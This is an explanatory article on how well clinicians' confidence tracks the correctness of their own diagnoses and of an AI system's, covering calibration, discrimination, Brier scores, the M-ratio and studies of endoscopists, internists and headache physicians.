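# Clinicians' insight into when their own diagnoses and an AI's are correct

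## What does it mean to know that a diagnosis is probably right?

Insight into diagnostic correctness is the degree to which a clinician's certainty about a diagnosis predicts whether it is correct. A clinician with good insight is right more often about the diagnoses she feels sure of than about those she doubts. Psychologists treat this as part of metacognition, a person's thinking about their own thinking. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now offer diagnoses too, and a clinician who sees an AI's diagnosis next to her own has to judge how likely each is to be right, usually before anyone can check either.

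Suppose an endoscopist, a doctor who inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, sees a small polyp. She has to judge what kind it is from its appearance alone, a task known as optical diagnosis. She is fairly sure it is an adenoma, a benign growth that can develop into cancer, but the AI system labels it "non-adenoma". If she wrongly overrules the AI, she removes a polyp that she could have left alone, and if she wrongly defers to it, she may leave an adenoma in the bowel. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, put 21 endoscopists in roughly this position, using videos of 504 lesions.

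Her situation raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Is she more confident when she is right than when she is wrong? Can she tell when the AI is likely to be right about polyps like this one? And does she use both judgments when she and the AI disagree and she has to choose? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. An endoscopist might know very well when her own diagnosis is likely to be wrong but have no idea when the AI's is. She might also have excellent insight into both and still side with herself every time out of habit or pride.

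A confidence rating is a clinician's stated certainty that her own diagnosis in a given case is right. Reverberi and colleagues collected it in words, from "very low" to "very high". Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and found that most researchers ask for a number. The reference diagnosis is the answer against which researchers score correctness. For a polyp, it is what a pathologist finds in the tissue under a microscope. Other studies rely on a panel of experts, who can be mistaken, or on a written case whose answer the researchers fixed in advance. Some studies have no reference diagnosis. Of the 77 reviewed, 20 did not measure or report accuracy, mostly because nobody had established what the patients actually had.

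Judged AI reliability is the clinician's own estimate of how likely the AI is to be right on a given case, whereas the AI confidence score is the certainty that the system displays. An endoscopist may see "90%" on the screen but put the chance nearer 60% because the image is blurred and she has seen the system misread blurred images before. She may also have to make her estimate without a score. In the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, the system displayed labels without percentages, and the endoscopists still had to say how confident it seemed.

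### Calibration and discrimination

Whether confidence "tracks" correctness is two questions, and weather forecasting is the usual example for separating them. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) imagine a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days. If her judgements are perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 700 of them. Calibration is this agreement between the stated probability of an event and how often it happens. One dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, since a 70% chance of rain is also a 30% chance of none. Likewise, an endoscopist who was 80% sure of a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong has not necessarily misjudged her certainty. But if, over many polyps, only 60% of her "80% sure" diagnoses are right, she is overconfident. If more than 80% are right, she is underconfident.

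Discrimination means giving different forecasts before wet days than before dry ones. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on 70% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. If her neighbour announces 99% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one, he is badly calibrated, because it never rains on his 90% days. But anyone who has learned this pattern can always tell from his forecast whether it will rain.

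Real people show the same split, though less starkly. Yates and colleagues put the same 29 general-knowledge questions (such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates) to 62 people in Beijing, most of them psychology students, and to 44 students at the University of Michigan. Each person picked one of two answers and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct. The groups did about equally well on the questions, and their probabilities were about equally accurate overall. The median American's average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the median Chinese participant, so the Americans were better calibrated. But the Chinese participants discriminated better, because their confidence was typically about 12 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, compared with 9 for the Americans. Two groups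 of students are weak evidence about national differences, but they are enough to show that measuring calibration cannot replace measuring discrimination.

Both matter when an endoscopist and an AI disagree, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of the polyps she examines look clear to her and half look doubtful, and she is right on 90% of the clear ones and 70% of the doubtful ones. The AI is right on 80% of each group, so she and the AI are each right on 80% overall. If she kept her own diagnosis on the clear polyps and took the AI's on the doubtful ones, she would be right on 85%.

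Suppose that she has calibration without discrimination and reports 80% confidence on every polyp. Her average confidence is exactly right, but she cannot tell when to switch to the AI's diagnosis. Suppose instead that she separates the clear polyps from the doubtful ones perfectly, but reports 99% confidence on the clear ones and 90% on the doubtful ones. She then trusts her own diagnosis over the AI's on every polyp, so she never switches. Either way, she loses the extra five points. If she is overconfident, she needs to lower her confidence. If she reports 80% every time, she needs to notice something about the polyps that she is currently missing, which is presumably harder to teach.

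### Trust in a system and trust in one answer

Much writing about AI in medicine concerns general trust in the technology. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed and interviewed colonoscopists after a trial in which polyp-detection software failed to show a benefit. One of their surveys asked about attitudes and beliefs before and after trying the software. A January 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, attributes the gap between how such systems perform alone and how endoscopists perform with them partly to "variable trust", meaning that some endoscopists accept the output uncritically and others dismiss valid alerts.

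A doctor can trust an AI system too much or too little, errors that Reverberi and colleagues call over-reliance and under-reliance. They also describe a different kind of pitfall, the opacity of reliability. A doctor may have an appropriate level of trust in the system and still be unable to tell whether its opinion on a particular patient is more or less reliable than her own.

A clinician can have the right level of general trust in an AI and still not know which of its diagnoses are wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 85 polyps out of 100. Knowing this figure lets an endoscopist set her general trust correctly, but it does not help her find the 15 errors. If she trusts the AI more, she accepts more of its errors along with its correct answers, and if she trusts it less, she rejects more of both. To separate them, she has to vary her trust from polyp to polyp. The general figure is still a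 sensible place to start. Reverberi and colleagues advise physicians to treat the AI as they would a colleague with slightly different expertise, weighing its record against their own and considering how uncertain it appears on the case at hand.

### What confidence changes in practice

A clinician's confidence in a diagnosis helps to determine what happens to the patient next. Meyer and Singh (2016) explain how in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*. An overconfident doctor stops asking about symptoms too soon, searches the records less thoroughly, orders fewer tests and sees no need to consult a colleague. An underconfident doctor does the reverse, which leads to unnecessary tests and referrals for the patient.

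The data fit this theory unevenly. Among the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, one found that hospital doctors in the United States ordered more tests when they were less confident, as expected. Another found that better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request further tests when they were unsure. But unnecessary medication was associated with underconfidence in one study and overconfidence in another, and one study linked higher confidence to more specialist referrals, the opposite of what Meyer and Singh's account suggests. Perhaps some doctors refer because they are sure what the specialist will find. How confidence relates to care seems to depend on the decision, so one cannot assume that a more confident doctor does less.

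Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians also treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they talk to one another, because they often can't observe accuracy directly. A team that listens most to its most confident member does well if that member is more confident when right than when wrong, and badly otherwise.

The obvious way for a clinician to acquire good insight is to state a degree of certainty, find out what was true, and adjust. Weather forecasters can do this daily because they can check the rain gauge the next morning. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decision-making, lists weather forecasters and bridge players among the rare well-calibrated thinkers, and treats them as hints about which environments foster good calibration.

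Clinicians often don't learn whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient recovers unaided, moves away or sees someone else. Aiyer and colleagues note that the true condition is often unknowable, and that clinicians may treat a lack of clear feedback as good news and become more confident. Meyer and Singh suspect that the problem is worse outside hospitals, where doctors may get delayed or less structured feedback, especially after referring their hardest cases to a specialist centre. They suggest this might explain why physicians in academic settings had shown better calibration than their peers elsewhere.

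The feedback clinicians do get can also be lopsided. An endoscopist who judges a polyp to be an adenoma removes it, and the laboratory tells her if she was wrong. If she judges it harmless and leaves it in place, the laboratory has no tissue to check. She would therefore hear about her false alarms but seldom about the adenomas she missed. Her knowledge of the AI's accuracy has the same gap, because she can't learn that it was wrong about a polyp the laboratory never examined.

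### Oskamp's clinicians and the study of calibration

In 1962 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a study in which undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists read 200 personality-test profiles of men admitted to a veterans' hospital. They had to decide whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient and state the probability that they were right. According to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), all three groups were overconfident in general. The undergraduates, for instance, were right on 70% of the profiles with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, however, all three groups were slightly underconfident, with 87% correct and 83% confidence. Overconfidence therefore depends on how hard the cases are and is not simply a trait that a clinician carries from case to case.

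Oskamp's better-known experiment followed in 1965. His paper, *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*, describes an experience he thought was common among psychologists. As they gather material about a person, they come to think they know that person pretty well, and eventually they feel confident enough to diagnose and perhaps to predict. To test whether this confidence was justified, Oskamp gave 32 participants a single patient's case in stages, adding information each time, and had them judge the case afresh at every stage. Participants became more overconfident as they read more. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage while their accuracy improved only modestly, according to *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), which adapted the staged design for undergraduates and hypothetical patients.

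The result comes from only one patient and concerns average confidence, so it is evidence about calibration. It does not settle whether clinicians can tell their sounder judgements from their weaker ones. But it does show one way that confidence can diverge from accuracy, since reading more makes people feel surer whether or not what they read helps. Aiyer and colleagues report a similar later finding, that clinicians were more confident when they had additional patient information, even if it had no diagnostic value.

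Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips turned scattered results like Oskamp's into a field of research. Their 1976 review goes back to 1906, when Ernest Cooke, an astronomer in Western Australia, rated his confidence in each of his weather predictions. Of those he marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". American forecasters in the late 1960s also did well. For the nearest forecast period, their stated chances of rain differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average. Most other people did poorly, and they were nearly always overconfident. In a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, participants were on average 72.4% certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions and got 63.8% of them right.

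Lichtenstein and colleagues also complained that hardly anyone had followed up the early work and that none of the later authors they covered had cited Oskamp. By 1976 there were several measures of calibration, but none was generally accepted, and none distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence.

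## How is insight into correctness measured?

Overconfidence is now usually measured with a subtraction that distinguishes it from underconfidence. It is harder to measure whether someone is more confident when right than when wrong, and the available measures can give different results for the same person. To see how, suppose that an endoscopist diagnoses 100 polyps, rates her confidence in each diagnosis at 90%, 70% or 50%, and then receives the laboratory result for each one.

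| Confidence rating | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65% |

Let f be the probability she states on a case, and let c be 1 if her diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

Overconfidence = mean of f − mean of c

The endoscopist's mean confidence is 76% and her accuracy is 65%, so she is overconfident by 11 percentage points. A negative difference would mean underconfidence. "Overconfidence" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimating one's own performance from "overplacement", which is wrongly believing that one does better than other people. The 11-point difference doesn't measure how the endoscopist thinks she compares with her colleagues.

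A calibration curve gives more detail by plotting the share of correct answers at each level of stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's curve runs along the diagonal. Hers lies below it throughout, at 80% correct for a stated 90%, 60% for 70% and 35% for 50%. The subtraction alone can hide miscalibration, because someone who is overconfident about hard cases and equally underconfident about easy ones can have an average difference of zero. But the curve needs a lot of data. Her lowest point is based on only 20 polyps, of which she got 7 right, and a person choosing between two diagnoses by coin toss would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time.

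### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The simplest measure of discrimination is the confidence gap:

Confidence gap = mean confidence when correct − mean confidence when wrong

The endoscopist's mean confidence is 80.2% on her 65 correct diagnoses and 68.3% on her 35 wrong ones, a gap of about 12 points. But this measure depends on how much of the confidence scale she uses. Suppose she disliked sounding unsure and said 90%, 85% and 80% where she now says 90%, 70% and 50%. She would still sort her polyps into the same three groups, but her gap would shrink to 3 points.

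The confidence AUC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings. Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong diagnosis, and count how often the correct one has the higher rating:

Confidence AUC = (pairs where the correct diagnosis has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 65 correct diagnoses with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 2,275 pairs. The correct diagnosis has the higher rating in 1,234 pairs, and the ratings tie in 707. Counting each tie as half gives (1,234 + 353.5) ÷ 2,275, or about 0.70. A value of 1 would mean that every correct diagnosis had a higher rating than every wrong one.

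"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain how to draw the curve. The researcher picks a cut-off, treats every rating at or above it as "high confidence", and calculates the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that fall into that group. For the endoscopist, a cut-off of 90% gives shares of 62% and 29%, and a cut-off of 70% gives 89% and 63%. The researcher then plots the first share against the second for each cut-off and joins the points. The area under the curve is the same 0.70.

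Many studies correlate confidence with correctness instead. Fleming and Lau advise against the usual correlation coefficients, because a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings can change the coefficients. In their extreme case, someone rates every answer "low" out of modesty, so the ratings don't show whether the person can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, even though they might do so well.

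No statistic can recover what such a person knew, and even the AUC falls when people leave part of the scale unused. If the endoscopist said "70%" whenever she now says "50%", her AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.66. If she said "90%" whenever she now says "70%", it would fall to 0.63. In both cases, her ratings would omit a distinction she is able to make. So a low AUC can mean that a clinician has little insight or that she didn't express it.

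### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = mean of (f − c)²

A lower score is better. A correct diagnosis given 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The endoscopist's total over 100 polyps is 21, so her score is 21/100 = 0.21.

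To see where that number comes from, researchers use a decomposition by Allan Murphy, a meteorologist. Group the cases by stated probability. For each group, let n be the number of cases, f the stated probability and s the share correct. Let N be the total number of cases and S the overall share correct. Then:

Brier score = S(1 − S) + Σ n(f − s)² ÷ N − Σ n(s − S)² ÷ N

The term S(1 − S) depends only on how often she is right, and it is largest when she is right half the time. For her it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

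The middle term measures miscalibration, the gap between her stated confidence and how often she was right. The gaps in her three groups are 10, 10 and 15 percentage points, and the term comes to 0.0125.

The last term, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates spread around her overall rate. It is subtracted because spread is useful. If she is right far more often in one group than in another, her ratings separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Her resolution is 0.03, so the sum is 0.2275 + 0.0125 − 0.03 = 0.21.

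Now suppose that a colleague diagnoses the same polyps, also gets 65 right, and gives a confidence of 65% every time.

| Measure | Endoscopist | Colleague who always says 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Mean confidence | 76% | 65% |
| Overconfidence | 11 points | 0 |
| Confidence gap | 12 points | 0 |
| Confidence AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.03 | 0 |
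| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2275 |

The colleague is perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is worse than the endoscopist's because she gains more from discriminating than she loses by being overconfident. If she said 80%, 60% and 35% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%, she would be calibrated too, and her score would improve to 0.1975.

The Brier score is a poor way to compare the insight of people who differ in skill or see different patients. A doctor who is right 90% of the time and says "90%" about every patient scores 0.09, much better than the endoscopist's 0.21, even though that doctor can't tell which diagnoses are wrong.

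### Allowing for skill

The confidence AUC has a similar problem, because an expert can have a higher AUC than a novice just by being a better diagnostician. Someone who guesses every diagnosis can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because the right ones are only lucky. As she gets better at diagnosis, more of her right answers rest on something she has seen, which gives her a basis for confidence. Fleming and Lau use "sensitivity" for how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, and "efficiency" for how well it does so relative to what her performance would allow.

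The usual measure of efficiency is the M-ratio, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012. It comes from signal detection theory, a model of how people choose between two options using noisy evidence. Imagine that each polyp produces an impression of "adenoma-ness" in the endoscopist's mind. Adenomas tend to produce stronger impressions than other polyps, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. She says "adenoma" when the impression exceeds some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it expresses how well she can tell the two kinds apart:

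d′ = z(share of adenomas she calls adenomas) − z(share of other polyps she calls adenomas)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

In this model, confidence depends on how far the impression lies from the threshold. An impression far above it makes the clinician sure of an adenoma, and one close to it leaves her in doubt. Researchers can use d′ and the threshold to calculate how well an ideal observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. They find meta-d′ by working backwards from the clinician's confidence ratings to the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them.

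M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

A value of 1 means that a clinician's confidence is as informative as it could be under the model. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between making the decision and rating confidence in it.

That interpretation depends on the model and can fail, as the example of the invented endoscopist shows. Suppose half of her 100 polyps are adenomas, and she correctly classifies 65% of the adenomas and 65% of the other polyps. Her d′ is then about 0.77. An ideal observer with that d′ and no preference for either answer would have a confidence AUC of about 0.63. Hers is 0.70, so her M-ratio is above 1, and she seems to know more about her own correctness than is possible from her evidence.

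She might simply have seen polyps of varying difficulty. She can see which images are sharp and which are blurred, but the simple model assumes a single level of difficulty, so it doesn't account for this knowledge. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) warns that mixing difficulty levels inflates such scores, and advises researchers not to assume that an M-ratio above 1 means extra information or that one below 1 means lost information. A person whose standard for "high confidence" drifts from case to case will have a lower M-ratio even if she has lost no information.

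Rahnev tested 17 measures on six large data sets in which people made simple visual judgements, such as whether a display contained more Xs or more Os. He first checked that the measures fall when confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness. He took a small share of the answers, lowered the confidence on the correct ones and raised it on the wrong ones, and all 17 measures fell.

He then compared easy and hard versions of the same tasks. The confidence AUC was much higher on the easy ones, with an average effect size of 2.29 (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large). The M-ratio was slightly lower on the easy ones, with an effect of −0.18, so it was mostly unaffected by difficulty, as its inventors intended. But it still rose somewhat when he recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, with an effect of 0.27, compared with 0.51 for the AUC.

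M-ratios are unstable from day to day. When Rahnev compared the same people's M-ratios on different days, the agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect, even with 400 judgements per person per day. With 100 judgements it was 0.23. The confidence gap was more stable, at 0.75 with 400 judgements, but possibly only because it partly reflects how good people are at the task, which is itself fairly stable. These figures come from a single data set. If they hold for medicine, a hospital that ranked its doctors by M-ratio would get a substantially different ranking on another day.

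The M-ratio also becomes erratic when d′ is small, because calculating it then means dividing by a number close to zero. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or roughly 69% correct, which would exclude the invented endoscopist. He still considers the M-ratio a good default because no alternative is clearly better, but he advises using it alongside other measures. Researchers keep proposing new measures, and *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* tests several on a face-matching task.

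For clinicians, the plain confidence AUC is often the more useful measure. An endoscopist deciding whether to ask for a second opinion needs to know how well her confidence separates her errors from her correct diagnoses, not whether an ideal observer with the same diagnostic ability could do better. The M-ratio is better for testing whether experts have more insight than novices, beyond being better at diagnosis.

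### Scales, cases and people

Medical studies differ in whether and how they use these tools. Of the 77 studies in the review by Aiyer and colleagues, 33 analysed how confidence related to accuracy. Thirteen used the overconfidence subtraction, 11 the confidence gap and 13 a correlation or regression, and some used more than one. Another 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but did not compare them in this way.

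Whether a study can measure calibration depends on the wording of its confidence scale. If an endoscopist says her confidence is "high" and she is right 75% of the time, nobody can say whether she is overconfident, because "high" is not a probability. Fleming and Lau make the same point about a rating of "4". Words can still be ranked, so a study that collects them can test discrimination with a confidence AUC, but it can't test calibration. A scale from 1 to 10 is a borderline case. Some people may mean 70% by "7" and others may mean "fairly sure", so a researcher who converts every 7 into 70% is assuming that everyone meant a probability.

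One method is to record an answer and the confidence in it on a single scale. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) asked 898 medical students and clinicians to judge statements about medical statistics by moving a slider. One end meant "I am sure that this claim is incorrect", the other meant "I am sure that this claim is correct", and the middle meant "I do not know".

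Measures of insight also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Aiyer and colleagues found 24 studies that let clinicians list several possible diagnoses, as they often would in practice. If an answer counts as correct whenever the true disease is somewhere on the list, a clinician can raise her accuracy by writing a longer list. It is then unclear whether her confidence should be compared with the chance that the diagnosis she thinks most likely is right or the chance that the list contains the true disease.

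Many studies also have too few cases per person. Suppose a doctor diagnoses four written cases and gets two right and two wrong. If her ratings are all different and she has no insight, there is a one in six chance that both correct answers will have higher ratings than both wrong ones, giving her a perfect AUC of 1. A doctor who gets all four right has no AUC, because she has no wrong answers to compare them with. Rahnev's data suggest a minimum of about 100 judgements per person. When he calculated each measure twice, from separate halves of a person's judgements, the two results correlated at 0.86 on average with samples of 100 but only at 0.42 with samples of 50.

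Hardly any medical study comes near that number. *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier studies of physicians' confidence used fewer than 10 cases. Its own study, on headaches, used 60. A study that gives several hundred doctors four cases each can show whether doctors are overconfident on average, but not which doctors have good insight.

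Researchers who pool answers from different doctors can also mistake differences between people for insight. For example, two doctors might each diagnose 100 patients. One diagnoses 80 correctly and always reports 90% confidence. The other diagnoses 60 correctly and always reports 70% confidence. Neither is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, so each has an AUC of 0.5. But if a researcher pools all 200 answers, the AUC is 0.62, because the more confident doctor is also more accurate.

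In the headache study, conversely, the more confident physicians were no more accurate than the others, but each physician tended to be more confident when right. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A nurse choosing which of two doctors to believe needs the more confident doctor to be right more often, while a doctor deciding when to ask for help needs her own confidence to be higher in the cases she gets right.

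Some researchers ask each person for only one rating, such as "How good are you at this, from 1 to 10?" In a well-known example, Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that the people who did worst on a test misjudged their performance the most, and concluded that incompetence leaves people unable to recognise it. Fleming and Lau object that researchers can't tell from a single rating whether someone is generally reluctant to admit poor performance or unable to notice it. They also point out that we should expect poor performers to give noisier ratings, since they have less evidence to go on. To show that the unskilled lack insight in some further sense, researchers would have to collect ratings case by case and calculate efficiency.

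### Is overconfidence partly an artefact?

Oskamp's clinicians were overconfident except on the easy profiles, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists long attributed this effect to flaws in thinking, such as searching memory only for evidence that supports one's answer. From the early 1990s, others argued that much of it comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse answers.

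The way questions are chosen can make people look overconfident. Most people would expect a city they have heard of to be larger than one they haven't, and they would usually be right. If a quiz-writer prefers surprising questions and picks the exceptions, participants' confidence will be too high for the quiz, even if it is reasonable for cities in general. The same could happen in medicine if researchers choose vignettes because they are instructive or because a rare disease looks like a common one. A doctor who is 90% sure of the common disease might be right about 90% of such patients at her clinic but wrong about most of those in the study.

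The other argument is that random error in stated confidence can look like misjudgement. Suppose a doctor has a 70% chance of being right on every case and knows it, but is careless with the slider and records 60% half the time and 80% the other half. She will be right on 70% of both groups, so her calibration curve will show underconfidence at 60% and overconfidence at 80%, although she has misjudged nothing. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether they looked at how often people were right for each stated probability or at what probabilities people stated for each rate of being right. They then reproduced both results with a model that added random error to people's true judgements.

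In this example the errors cancel out, and the doctor's average confidence is still 70%, but at the ends of the scale they don't cancel out. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) consider questions with two possible answers, where confidence runs from 50% to 100%. If someone is purely guessing, a random error can only push her rating above 50%, which makes her look overconfident. If she is certain and right, a random error can only push it below 100%, which makes her look underconfident. Random errors alone therefore produce some overconfidence on hard questions and some underconfidence on easy ones.

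Juslin and colleagues also describe a problem that arises even without slips. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error in measured accuracy produces an equal and opposite error in measured overconfidence. Suppose four doctors all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. On a short test, two score 80% and two score 70% by chance. The first two appear underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5, so overconfidence correlates perfectly with poor performance, even though all four have the same true accuracy and confidence. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of general-knowledge questions and corrected for this problem and for effects at the ends of the scale, the hard-easy effect almost vanished.

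Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned the argument into a general condition. Across a series of tests, let A be the share correct on each test and F the mean confidence. The hard-easy effect means that A and overconfidence (F − A) move in opposite directions, or in other words that their covariance is negative:

cov(A, F − A) = cov(A, F) − var(A)

This is negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, which is nearly always the case because accuracy on a short test varies by chance. Even a person who is perfectly calibrated on every question will show the effect, as will a student who answers at random. Merkle concludes that the presence of the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. Its size may still be informative, since the part due to chance shrinks as tests get longer.

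The critics didn't show that all overconfidence is an illusion. Harvey (1997) replied that some remained after researchers corrected how they chose questions, and that those who blamed random error were using "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. Sieck and colleagues (2007) cite work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky as evidence that choosing questions differently is not enough to remove the effect. Juslin and colleagues answer that much of the evidence for a real bias came from deliberately difficult questions, which would produce apparent overconfidence whether or not the bias existed. This debate is more about quizzes than clinical practice, where a doctor who is 11 points too confident about a fair sample of her own patients has a practical problem whatever the cause.

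A claim that weaker doctors are more overconfident deserves more suspicion. Lakhlifi and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between accuracy and overconfidence in the headache study, but some of it must arise because overconfidence is calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence. One precaution is to calculate accuracy from half of each doctor's cases and overconfidence from the other half, so that the same luck doesn't affect both figures. Noise is less of a problem for findings about discrimination, because random slips make the ratings of right and wrong answers overlap more, which tends to hide insight rather than create the appearance of it.

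### Measuring judgements about an AI

The same formulas apply to clinicians' judgments of the AI's reliability. Let f be the clinician's estimated probability that the AI is right on a case, and let c be 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calculation no longer depends on whether the clinician's own diagnosis is correct.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 polyps. For 60 of them, an endoscopist puts the AI's chance of being right at 90%, and it is right on 51. For the other 40, she puts it at 60%, and it is right on 29. Her average estimate is 78%, only 2 points below the AI's actual accuracy, so her general trust in the system is about right. But the AUC for her judgements is 0.59, not far above the 0.5 she would get by estimating 80% for every polyp.

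The M-ratio is harder to apply to a person's confidence in the AI's answers. It compares her confidence with the evidence behind her own decision, but she can't observe how the AI reached its answer, so it is unclear what her d′ should be. The confidence gap and the AUC can be calculated without assuming a value for d′. Many studies of AI advice record only how often people follow right and wrong advice, which doesn't separate their beliefs about the AI from their decisions about whether to follow it.

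An endoscopist can also score well without any special knowledge of the AI. Suppose that she and the AI are each right on 80% of polyps, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible diagnoses. Out of 100 polyps, they will agree on 68, and the AI will be right on 64 of those. They will disagree on 32, and the AI will be right on 16. If she rates the AI as reliable when it agrees with her and unreliable when it doesn't, her AUC will be 0.80. Her ratings are informative, because two independent opinions that match are more likely to be right than either alone. But she only has to choose between her own diagnosis and the AI's on the 32 polyps where they disagree, and her AUC on those is 0.5 because she gives them all the same rating. Researchers who want to know whether clinicians can tell when to defer to an AI therefore need to analyse the disagreements separately.

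## Do clinicians' confidence ratings follow the correctness of their diagnoses?

Two studies of physicians reading written cases seem to give different answers. In the first, American internists were almost as confident about cases they nearly always got wrong as about cases they usually got right. In the second, French physicians were overconfident, but their confidence was a moderately good guide to which of their decisions were correct. Much of the disagreement comes from the cases and comparisons the researchers chose.

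### Two studies of written cases

Lakhlifi and colleagues cite the American study, published in 2013, as evidence that physicians are overconfident. In that study, 118 general internists each diagnosed four cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their mean confidence was only slightly lower for the harder cases, at 6.4 compared with 7.2.

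If a rating of 7.2 meant 72%, the internists were about 17 percentage points too confident on the easier cases and 58 points too confident on the harder ones. These figures are rough because the internists weren't rating their confidence as a probability, but 6.4 out of 10 still seems too high for the harder cases, where they were right one time in seventeen. The researchers concluded that physicians' confidence may be relatively insensitive to both accuracy and difficulty.

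In the French study, by Lakhlifi and colleagues, 52 general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists read 60 descriptions of patients with acute headaches. They decided whether each patient needed urgent investigation (within 24 hours) or could wait. Half of the cases contained at least one "red flag", such as fever, a stiff neck or a headache that began suddenly, which made them urgent under official guidelines. After each decision, the physicians rated their confidence on a slider from "I make my decision randomly" to "I am sure of my decision". The researchers recorded the two ends as 50% and 100%, since a random choice between two answers is right half the time.

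The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and their mean confidence was 87.5%, so they were overconfident by about 9 points. All but six were overconfident. The median physician was 4 points more confident when right than when wrong, and the M-ratio for the group was about 0.60.

Converting an M-ratio into an approximate confidence AUC makes it easier to interpret. The physicians' average d′ was 1.77. A physician with that d′ and no bias towards either answer would have an AUC of about 0.77 if her confidence reflected all of her evidence. With an M-ratio of 0.60, her AUC would be about 0.67, meaning that she would be more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. Even this may overstate the physicians' insight, because the cases varied in difficulty, which tends to inflate the M-ratio.

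| | American internists | French physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 118 | 52 |
| Cases per physician | 4 | 60 |
| Possible answers | Any diagnosis | Urgent or not urgent |
| Share correct | 55.3% (easier), 5.8% (harder) | 78.6% |
| Mean confidence | 7.2 and 6.4 out of 10 | 87.5% |
| Main comparison | Easier and harder cases | Right and wrong answers |

The French task left less room for overconfidence. A physician who is right on 78.6% of cases can be overconfident by at most about 21 percentage points, even if she is certain every time. For the internists' harder cases, the maximum was 94 points.

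The harder American cases were also unusually hard, with only 5.8% of answers correct. A case that hard probably looks like some other disease, and a doctor who mistakes it for that disease may see no reason to doubt herself. Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025) report a case of this kind in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. They showed 252 people, most of them students, seven cases with photographs and five possible diagnoses for each. More confident answers were generally more likely to be correct, and each extra point on a 10-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.27. At that rate, someone with a 50% chance of being right at a rating of 5 would have a 72% chance at a rating of 9.

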